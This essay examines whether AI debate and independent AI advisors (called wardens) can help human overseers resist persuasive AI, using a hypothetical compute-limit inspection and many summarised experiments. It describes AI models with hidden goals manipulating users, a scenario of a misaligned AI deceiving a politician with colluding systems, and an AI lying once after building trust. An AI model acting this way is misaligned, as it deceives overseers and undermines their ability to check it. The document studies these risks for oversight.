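# Independent AI Advisors and AI Debate as Aids to Human Overseers

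## What is being proposed, and for whom?

An overseer is a person or body whose job is to check an organization from outside, such as an arms inspector, an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee. Overseers see little of the organization's work directly, so they depend on documents, explanations and briefings from its staff. An organization with very capable AI can use it to prepare all of this material and, increasingly, to deliver it in conversation. This gives the organization a persuasive advantage, meaning it is better able to convince overseers of the conclusion it wants, whether true or false.

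Researchers have proposed two ways to help human overseers. One is to give them their own AI advisor. The other is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Debate comes from scalable oversight, a field that studies how weaker supervisors can check stronger AI systems. Most work in that field is aimed at training and testing AI models, so inspectors and legislators who used debate would be adapting a method developed mainly for another purpose.

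Overseers depended on the organizations they supervised long before AI. A paper from DCAF, a Geneva center that studies the governance of security services, describes members of parliamentary oversight committees resorting to tools available to any member of parliament, such as written questions, to try to get the information they need. In the United States, an essay from the Hoover Institution attributes many of the problems with intelligence oversight to Congress itself, which has limited expertise and weak power over the intelligence budget. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in an interview with Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

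Governments and their overseers already use AI in their dealings with each other, so far for clerical work. British civil servants use a search and summary tool to analyze what parliamentarians have said, so that they can brief ministers and prepare for debates. DSIT's *Parlex*, the technology ministry's public record of the tool, reports about 400 pilot users. British officials may also use AI to draft replies to written parliamentary questions, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025), though officials review every reply. Irish departments forbid civil servants to generate such answers with AI, according to the Irish Examiner's *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*. Legislators also use AI. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) describes research that found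 AI-written text in up to 15% of parliamentary speeches in Britain and Sweden.

None of this amounts to manipulation. The worry is that the same channel could be used to manipulate once the organization at the other end has a much stronger system and something to hide, given findings such as those in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). A legal right to step in would not be enough. As the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out, the law can ensure that someone can overrule an AI system, but not that they still know when to.

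### A panel with two days to decide

In a hypothetical case, several governments run a joint AI project under an agreement that caps the computing power any training run may use and requires each new model to pass tests for dangerous abilities. The project finishes a run and tells a five-person inspection panel that the run stayed within the limit and the model passed its tests. The panel has two days to accept or reject these claims. The project's own AI wrote the technical summary and can answer questions at any hour.

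*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover tries to prove that it is complying with an agreement, whether or not it is, and the verifier checks. A prover can be a company or a government, and a verifier can be a government body or a third party. Here the project is the prover and the panel is the verifier.

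The project's one-sentence statement holds more claims than it seems to. In the framework of Baker and colleagues, a prover declares its large-scale uses of computing, and the verifier then has four things to establish:

- The prover really did what it declared.
- What it declared obeys the rules.
- The data centers it declared did no other large-scale work.
- The prover has no hidden data centers.

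The panel therefore has to check, among other things, whether the operation count is right, whether the model that passed the tests is the one the run produced, and whether some of the training took place on machines missing from the logs. A prover who wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so doing three of them well gives little assurance if another is weak.

Baker and colleagues propose physical and human methods for these checks: security features in chips, devices that tap network traffic or measure power use, whistleblower programs, interviews, and intelligence work. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technical ones. An AI advisor or a debate would help the panel interpret the results of these methods, but would not replace any of them.

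### An ordinary briefing is a consultancy

On the first morning, the panel gets a briefing. One well-informed party makes its case, and less informed people ask questions and then decide. Debate researchers call this arrangement consultancy and use it as the one-sided comparison for debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a consultancy had three rounds. An AI consultant argued for a position the researchers assigned it, whether true or false, and the judge (the person or AI model who makes the final decision) asked questions. The consultant then answered them and presented its final evidence.

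The weak point is that the judge has to draw out whatever the consultant avoids mentioning. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) sorted judges' mistakes by cause, and by far the most common one in consultancy was a failure to extract the key evidence. Judges asked for evidence against the consultant's answer but often failed to get it. The panel would be in a similar or worse position, since an inspector who has never heard of a second data center has no reason to ask for its logs.

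The comparison has limits. Inspectors can interview engineers separately, demand original files and come back next month. An organization caught lying to them may also be punished, whereas a laboratory consultant faces no penalty for lying.

### The two remedies

An AI advisor works for the overseer and comments on what the organization says. In its broad form, it also reads the files, explains them and suggests questions. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) imagines a "deep briefing" tool that would almost instantly compile a decision brief that takes a team of analysts days. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that courts and Congress could question AI systems about an agency's decision, and so get enough cheap expertise to assess, at least somewhat, whether the agency acted correctly. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*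 notes that legislatures often lack both access and capacity. It calls for more AI in the legislative and judicial branches, and for AI systems that search the records of government AI use for suspicious behavior.

The warden is a narrower kind of advisor, with the most exact rules. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), an AI that may have a hidden goal sends the person a message. The warden, which can read the whole conversation but none of the other AI's private reasoning, then either sends the person a private note or stays silent. The person replies, and the cycle repeats until the person has to choose. The warden never communicates with the other AI and cannot block its messages. In the inspection, a panel member might ask the project's AI about peak power use, get a fluent reply about the average, and see a note from the warden pointing out the switch.

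In a debate, AIs argue opposing sides in front of a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used two copies of the same model, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. Both wrote at the same time within a round, seeing only the earlier rounds, because earlier work suggested that judges favor whoever speaks second. The judge read the exchange and picked a statement. In some versions, the judge could also question either debater. For the panel, one AI would argue that the run stayed within the limit and another that it went over. The theory of why the truth should have an advantage in such a debate is disputed.

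People make the final decision in both arrangements. The important difference, I̶n̶ practice, is that a debater must disagree and an advisor need not.

An advisor that finds nothing wrong with the project's statement can tell the panel so, and the panel then has to decide how far to trust the advisor. The opposing debater has to make the best case it can against the project even when the project is honest, and the panel has to recognize when that case is weak. Somebody must also supply these systems. Collins (2026) reports in *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* that the European Parliament's new platform for legislative work, for example, runs on models from outside developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

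### Evidence, expertise and resistance to persuasion

An overseer can make a mistake because they lack evidence, because they lack the expertise to interpret it, or because a skilled persuader talked them out of a sound judgment. Independent AI advisors and AI debate do not help equally with all three problems.

| What the panel lacks | Example | AI advisor | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Logs from a data center that the project left out | Indirect help: it can notice gaps and suggest what to demand | Helps only if the opposing debater can search records the panel has not seen |
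| Expertise | Nobody can tell whether the operation count fits the power readings | Direct help, if the advisor is competent and honest | Direct help: each debater explains the matter and attacks the other's explanation |
| Resistance to persuasion | A confident answer late on the second day ends the questioning | Direct help; this is the warden's purpose | Helps if the two debaters are about equally skilled |

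The evidence row is the easiest to misjudge from the published experiments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could quote from a story that the judge could not read. Because of this difference in access, called an information asymmetry, the debate gave the judge evidence as well as arguments. An inspection would match that setting only if the project opened its records to an AI whose job is to argue against it. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no privileged access to the answers and relied on a capability gap, a difference in ability between debater and judge. Their setting is closer to an inspection where the debaters know a lot about AI training but have seen no more of the project than the panel has.

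Human overseers also have limited time. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists limited attention among the bottlenecks in human supervision, separately from limited expertise. Five experts with two days to review a million documents would still need help with the reading, which an advisor can give and a short debate mostly cannot.

### Inspectors settle facts, legislators also weigh values

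The panel's question, whether the run stayed within the limit, has a right answer even if nobody outside the project knows it. If a parliamentary committee then had to decide whether to raise the limit, it would face factual questions, such as how dangerous larger models would be, but it would also have to judge how much risk is acceptable, for what benefit, and who should bear it. Baker and colleagues make a related distinction when they note that proving a run used fewer than X operations, or that a test score was below Y, does not show whether those rules address the policy concern.

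A committee could use AI debate for the factual parts of its question and decide the rest itself. An advisor could go a little further. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that AI systems could point out tradeoffs and identify who wins and who loses under each policy, but warns that the framing might manipulate deliberation instead of informing it. That risk seems to me harder to test for than factual error, because researchers have no correct answers to check against when the question is about values.

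### How experiments score a judge

For factual questions, researchers have an answer key, and judge accuracy is the share of decisions that match it. The chance level is the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% when there are two possible answers. A baseline is the accuracy to which researchers compare a result. It can be the accuracy of the same judges before they read any arguments, of judges who work without help, or of judges after a consultancy. Differences between accuracies are in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 50% is 10 percentage points, although it is also a 25% relative increase.

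The measured benefit of debate depends heavily on the baseline. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, a gain of 16.3 percentage points. The judges started below chance, which can happen when many people share a misconception, and the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Their final accuracy was only 7.6 points above chance. It was about 9 points above the 48.75% that other judges reached after a consultancy, though those judges had started at 51.25%.

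Accuracy measured in the laboratory can also mislead an inspectorate. Experimenters commonly have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. Real organizations may comply far more than half of the time. If 19 in 20 comply, a panel can be right 95% of the time by believing all of them, but it will never catch a violation. An overseer therefore needs to know both how often judges accept false statements and how often they reject true ones. Wachowiak and colleagues measure something close to this pair: how often people make the choice that a manipulative AI wanted, and how often they still make the right choice when the AI is honestly helping them.

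Most participants in these studies were members of the public who spent a short time on a question in which they had no stake. The judges in the study by Carro and colleagues read a few hundred words of argument about subjects such as supersonic aircraft. The five inspectors would know more about their subject, could talk to one another and would have two days. But they would face far more material and an organization with a stake in their decision.

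## How persuasive are AI systems compared with people?

An organization could always send a good human advocate to brief its overseers, so the important question for the panel is how much persuasive power an AI adds. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test so far. The researchers ran four experiments, with a total of 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants, and registered their plans before collecting the data.

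In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the final ratings of its participants and those of the control group.

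The researchers sought strong human opponents for the AI. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue about and were paid for about eight hours of research. The researchers also selected the most persuasive members of the public through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers, who earned £140 an hour, had typically tried to persuade people in around 10,000 conversations over their careers. The best performers in each group won up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, which grew with their success relative to the AI.

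| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of research, five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
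| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people's opinions by about 13 points, and the human debaters moved them by about 8. An excellent human advocate would therefore have achieved most of the AI's effect. If opinions about policy are a fair guide, the remedies need to cancel the other five points or so.

Coaching did little for the debaters. The tool let them practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Measured within each experiment separately, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from a calculation that pools the experiments.)

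The fourth experiment measured behavior, namely how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years competed with an AI for these donations. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A parliamentary committee that returns to a subject over a year might benefit from this fading, but a panel that votes on the second day would not.

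### The AI wins by making more claims, faster

The elite debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

The limits cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no remaining difference between AI and human persuaders. They do not know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the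 one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

A panel could use this finding to set rules for its briefings. It could refuse to chat with the project's AI and accept only a fixed number of written claims, each with the record that supports it. Earlier experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) give some support for preferring written claims to chat. Conversations with an AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A real technical summary would be far longer than 200 words, though, and might persuade more.

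I expect such a rule to help, but less than the tie with the debaters might suggest. The slowed-down AI still moved people by almost 10 points, so the panel would still face an AI about as persuasive as a champion debater. An AI with a week to choose its twelve best claims might also do better than one that had to choose them during a chat. The experiment limited speed and length together, so it does not show which matters more.

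However, an organization could use a strict limit as an excuse to leave out an awkward log file. It makes sense to limit the organization's arguments, but the limit should not extend to its records.

### Persuasive models make more false claims

In the 2025 experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, to rate 466,769 claims from the conversations. It rated 81% of them as accurate.

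Accuracy tended to fall where persuasiveness rose. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, rather than only to be as persuasive as possible, raised the average persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the draft reply likely to be most persuasive. For open models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

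They estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive features would make about 22 claims per conversation, and that 30% of them, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation they studied contained about one inaccurate claim.

The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell further but its persuasiveness did not rise. An organization could therefore mislead its inspectors without anyone deciding to lie, just by asking its AI to make the strongest factual case. It would not need the largest model either, since the selection method made a small open model, of a size that can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Personal information about the listener added less than one point, so files on individual inspectors would help little with this kind of persuasion.

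These models are from 2025 or earlier. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Participants mostly could not tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

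An overseer could require the organization's AI to tell the truth, and there is evidence that this would matter. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing it to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. The overseer would have to verify that the organization's AI was running under such an instruction, and even then the AI could choose which facts to mention.

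### Laboratory persuasion and real persuasion

Several writers doubt that these results generalize well beyond the laboratory. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for Forethought, places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense, including deception, relationship-building and mass influence. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to experiments in contrived settings, and points out that the donations in the charity experiment were fractions of a pound. A December follow-up, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), keeps that estimate for the real world but places AI between professional and peak human level in the laboratory.

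Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that being persuasive is easy, but getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The American midterm elections of November 2026 fit this account. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that one campaign used chatbots to canvass by text message and reported replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Tadepalli calls persuasion experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants had signed up to pay attention.

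I think the attention argument is right about voters but mostly irrelevant to inspectors. A panel's job is to read the project's summary and listen to its answers, so in this respect an inspection is more like the laboratory than an election campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the 2025 experiments, made a similar point about jurors. In Temple Law School's *bots facts and persuasion* (2025), he tells a law professor that he expects fact-heavy persuasion would work on them as long as they pay attention to the information, but that the researchers have not directly tested this.

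Another of Tadepalli's points does apply to inspectors. People who volunteer for these studies may hold their views weakly, and they trust the AI by default, while inspectors know that the organization has an interest in the outcome and know more about the subject. Knowledge seems to help a little. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

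### Would inspectors resist better?

The experiment closest to the panel's factual question is in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Participants took a quiz of ten two-option questions, with a reward for correct answers. While they answered, a persuader in a chat window pushed them toward the right option on some questions and the wrong one on others. The persuaders were either people, who earned money when they succeeded, or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

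Participants chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when the AI argued for it and 35% of the time when a human did. They chose the right answer 89% of the time when the AI argued for it and 85% of the time when a human did. The AI's advantage over humans was therefore larger when it argued for the wrong answer, although participants still rejected that answer more than half the time.

The quiz takers were not allowed to search the web, whereas inspectors can demand files and run their own calculations. I would guess this makes a large difference for claims the panel has time to check and very little difference for the others. With dozens of claims and two days, the panel may have to leave most of them unchecked.

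Experience in checking documents may not be enough to protect people from AI persuasion. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company. When they questioned its recommendation, it produced more supporting statistics. When they pressed further, it apologized and flattered them but kept its conclusion. GPT-4 is an old model, and the study had no human persuader for comparison. The result is still a bad sign for AI consultancy, which relies on such questioning. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat.

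Inspectors, unlike the participants in the 2026 experiments, would also usually know that they were talking to an AI. This knowledge may make them easier to persuade. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) reports that participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against their view. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed it was a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. The effect may be weaker for inspectors, who have a professional reason to argue back, but nobody seems to have tested it on people in such a role.

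### Trust earned over months

All of these experiments measure how well an AI can persuade a stranger in minutes. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that this is the wrong scenario to consider. In its example, a politician has long received good advice from an AI. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI suggests that a longtime human advisor is disloyal. A think tank report and many emails from constituents seem to support this, but AI systems produced or amplified much of this material. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI offers only the weakest counterarguments.

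The politician in this story has good reason to believe the AI, since it has usually been right and ignoring it has gone badly, so no single message has to be unusually persuasive. The essay deliberately assumes a bad case, in which the AI is trying hard to deceive, other AI systems may be colluding with it, and nobody has taken precautions. But an inspectorate that deals with the same organization's AI every month could develop this kind of trust without any collusion.

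In the quiz experiment, the AI's influence declined as the quiz went on. Liu and colleagues attribute this to participants discovering that it was unreliable. But that AI gave bad advice about half of the time. People would have little chance to discover that an AI was unreliable if it was dishonest only on a single important question.

Suppose the project's AI answers 200 of the panel's questions truthfully over a year and then lies about the one that matters. If the panel checks one answer in ten at random, it has a 90% chance of missing the lie, and every truthful answer it checks gives it another reason to trust the system. No experiment has followed overseers through a relationship like this, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the subjects for future research. In the meantime, a panel would do better to check the answers its verdict most depends on, however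 reliable the system has been.

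## Does an AI advisor on the overseer's side protect against a persuasive AI?

Inspectors with two days to check dozens of claims need to know which answers to examine more closely. A warden, an AI advisor on the overseer's side, could point these out during the conversation. In an experiment with people, a warden more than halved the success of a manipulative AI. But it also talked some people out of good decisions, so its value to an overseer depends on how often organizations try to manipulate the overseer and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

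### How a warden works

Wachowiak and colleagues made their warden from an ordinary commercial language model and about a page of instructions. After each message from the other AI, the warden decides as follows whether to send the person a note:

1. It looks for warning signs, such as false urgency, guilt, a bogus claim of authority, a suspicious claim that someone could verify, pressure that grows after the person resists, or an attempt to get around normal procedure.
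2. It stays silent if the request looks routine, if the person is coping well, if it has nothing new to add, or if its concern is only a guess.
3. Otherwise, it writes a note that rates the risk as medium or high, explains the problem in two or three sentences and suggests one thing to do.

In one scenario, a coding assistant asked for access to a user's whole home directory to build a simple website. The warden pointed out that this would expose all of the user's personal files, which the project did not need.

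This warden sees only the conversation, so it could notice an evasive answer about peak power but not a data center that nobody had mentioned. It might also flag little in a calm technical summary with thirty claims, several of them wrong, yet AI systems seem to persuade mainly by making many factual claims. To catch those errors, an advisor would need access to the panel's records, and instructions to check each claim against them. The experiment did not test such an advisor.

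### What the warden prevented, and what it cost

The 120 participants each made four decisions while talking to an AI: which of two candidates to hire, which folders to open to a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund that earned the broker a high fee. In the other two, it was honestly trying to help. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions, and the others had none. The warden was an older, weaker model than the AI it monitored.

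People made the choice the manipulative AI was steering them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden lowered the manipulative AI's success rate by 45 percentage points in the investment decision, 39 in the file decision and 38 in the board decision. In the hiring decision, the drop was 19 points and could have been due to chance.

When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often. In the hiring scenario, the warden mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment scenario, some honest assistants recommended the fund with the best expected return, and the warden treated this as possible manipulation. This reinforced the worries of users who were already nervous about the worst case.

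Some of these errors were mild. In the file scenario, users who turned down an honest request usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file the assistant needed. An inspection panel could likewise ask for another log instead of rejecting the project's statement. A false alarm would then delay the panel by an hour rather than lead it to a wrong verdict.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, with AI models playing the people. The manipulative AI succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden. A warden as capable as the manipulative AI reduced this to 10.8%, and one no more capable than the simulated person reduced it to 13.5%. The second result is encouraging for overseers, who may only have access to a weaker system than the organization's.

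Simulated people are a poor guide to real ones, however. They followed the warden's advice much more closely than the human participants did, and they were harder to manipulate in the first place. By contrast, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that AI targets in another test may have given in more easily than people would. A weak warden may also be better at spotting guilt-tripping and false urgency than a wrong operation count, which takes technical skill to catch.

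### When is a warden worth having?

Suppose that a share *p* of an overseer's briefings is manipulative and the rest are honest. If the results with people carried over exactly, a warden would prevent 35*p* bad decisions in every 100 briefings and spoil 8.6(1 − *p*) good ones. The two are equal when *p* is about 20%, at which point the warden would prevent 7 bad decisions and spoil about 7 good ones.

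The two mistakes rarely cost the same. If accepting a false statement is *k* times as costly as rejecting an honest one, the warden breaks even when

*p* = 8.6 / (8.6 + 35*k*).

In the simulations, the warden prevented fewer bad decisions (22.3 points) and spoiled more good ones (14.8 points), which makes the break-even share higher.

| Cost of accepting a false statement, relative to rejecting an honest one | Break-even share, results with people | Break-even share, simulations |
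|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 57% |
| Equal | 20% | 40% |
| Twice | 11% | 25% |
| Five times | 5% | 12% |
| Ten times | 2% | 6% |

If 19 in 20 organizations are honest, the warden would prevent fewer than two bad decisions per 100 briefings and spoil about eight good ones. The warden would then be worth using only if missing a violation is at least about five times as bad as wrongly accusing an honest organization. That seems likely for a panel checking whether a dangerous model passed its tests, but it may not be true for an ombudsman handling routine complaints about late payments.

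The 8.6 is the least certain number in this calculation. It comes from only about 240 decisions, so the true value could be close to zero or about twice as high. Doubling it would raise the break-even share at equal costs from 20% to 33%.

A panel also has to decide how much weight to give a single note. In the simulations, the warden sent slightly more than twice as many high-risk notes when the assistant was manipulative as when it was honest. If 5% of briefings are manipulative, one high-risk note raises the probability of manipulation only to about 10%. Medium-risk notes were more common with honest assistants. The panel should therefore treat a note as a reason to ask another question, not as evidence against the project.

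### Would better warnings solve the problem?

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested what warnings could achieve if manipulation were easy to detect. Its 488 participants asked an AI for advice on a topic such as managing money, and the AI secretly steered them toward a harmful belief, such as one favoring high-risk decisions. About half used DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative messages. After the AI's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, users could open any labeled message to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic behind it and the hidden motive it might serve.

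Participants without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points toward the harmful belief on a 100-point scale. Those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also trusted the persuasive AI's intentions much less, although the drop in their intention to act on its advice was smaller.

An overseer could not get these warnings in practice, because they came from the manipulating AI. Before each reply, it wrote a plan naming the tactic and hidden motive it was about to use, and DISARM displayed them. When Smith and colleagues tried a separate AI that could see only the conversation, it agreed with human labelers barely more often than chance. The two labelers agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the difficulty is that people differ about what counts as manipulation. The experiment also had no honest assistant, so it does not show how many good decisions such warnings would spoil.

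*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports a less ideal test. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI instructed to try to steer them in 10 of its 28 turns. A second AI read the conversation, and for some participants an animated dog barked when that AI detected steering. People followed the steering 71.7% of the time without help and 53.7% of the time with these warnings. When they had to write a reply to each warning before continuing, they followed it 63.0% of the time, which was not clearly lower than without help.

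The AI watchdog missed about one of the ten planned attempts and raised about four alarms at turns where the researchers had planned none. At that rate, it would raise about six false alarms in an entirely honest conversation of the same length. An inspectorate that held such conversations every week would soon have good reason to ignore its alarms.

Participants who received warnings were steered less often, but they showed no greater awareness of the steering. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the planned attempts, and the warnings did not change this. An overseer would therefore learn little by asking inspectors whether the project's AI had tried to manipulate them.

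Smith and colleagues worry that warnings could reassure people into continuing a conversation they should leave, because the presence of a warning interface suggests that someone has the danger under control. They call this a "protective honeypot". Even with DISARM, participants offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages. The experiment could not measure whether participants would have left, because everyone had to send at least seven messages.

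Inspectors are often better off leaving the conversation. After a serious warning, they could stop chatting with the project's AI and ask for the original records in writing. A panel could adopt this rule before the inspection starts, so that nobody has to decide in the middle of a persuasive exchange.

### A short briefing may do much of the work

An AI advisor has to protect better than simpler measures, such as a written warning. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI instructed to change their views. Some participants first read a short paragraph explaining that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that such models may present only one side. This kind of warning cut the AI's effect by about 48%. Telling people which side the AI would take had no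 clear additional benefit, and the warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

The warden cut the manipulative AI's success by 54%, which is a similar figure, but one figure measures a change in political opinion and the other a choice between options, so they do not show which method is better. The researchers in the warden experiment did not tell participants in advance that some of the assistants were manipulative, and they mixed in honest ones partly to keep people from guessing. Some of the warden's benefit may therefore have come from letting people know that manipulation was possible. Wachowiak and colleagues do not know how much of the benefit came from the warden's presence, from its alerts or from the advice in them.

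Inspectors already know that the organization has an interest in the outcome, so a general warning would probably help them less than it helped the public. Part of the warden's effect may also be smaller for them. To be useful, the advisor would then have to tell them something specific that they had missed. In the simulations, the manipulative AI's success was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed alert. That suggests specific advice matters, but the recipients were AI models that did nearly everything the warden suggested.

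### Would overseers know when to trust their advisor?

Once inspectors have an advisor, they have to judge two AI systems instead of one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people learn from experience how much to trust an AI. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, the advisor was always right, always wrong or right half of the time, depending on the group. The fifth discussion tested how much this record affected people's trust.

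The third experiment is the most relevant to inspectors who start with a sound judgment. For each participant's fifth discussion, the researchers picked the question that person had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of people who gave up their correct answer.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
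|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| Participants never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the correct answers trusted the reliable AI far more than the unreliable one. This was sensible, but it also let the reliable AI mislead most of them on the fifth question. Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time talked 48% of people out of a correct answer they had held with 95% confidence on average. The reliable AI's rate was 38%, a difference that could be chance, so the AI's record seems to have made no difference to people who got no feedback.

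Feedback helped less when participants were initially unsure of their answer. In the first experiment, people who had just learned that the AI had been wrong four times in a row still adopted its answer 61% of the time. In the second, which gave no feedback, about 90% of people adopted the AI's answer regardless of its record.

These results cast doubt on the idea that people will gradually learn how much to trust an advisor. Jones and colleagues found that trust in the AI was high from the first conversation and fell only when people learned of its mistakes. Without feedback, participants often rejected false claims about subjects they felt sure of, but doing so did not make them more skeptical of the AI the next time.

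An honest advisor also can't count on the truth to make it more convincing. Across the four experiments, an AI that argued for the truth had an advantage of only about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer. The advantage was about 17 points among people who were 90% confident, mainly because those who were confidently right were hard to mislead. Inspectors would want an advisor most when they are unsure, and then a wrong note would be about as convincing as a right one.

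Participants also could not tell mistakes from deception. When the AI had been wrong every time, they thought honest error was about as likely as an instruction to mislead them, although the researchers had given it that instruction. An inspector who noticed a false statement from the project's AI might therefore mistake a lie for an error.

Most participants were students, nobody paid them for correct answers, and the relationship lasted only five short conversations. Professional inspectors might be more careful. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, but only 3% of the ratings were at the advanced level, so this is weak evidence about real specialists. People who enjoy thinking hard resisted persuasion better, so inspectorates may want to consider this trait when hiring.

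### Oversight rarely reveals who was right

The participants who learned to judge the AI saw the correct answer within moments of each decision. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often late, unclear or missing. Feedback on inspections has all of these problems.

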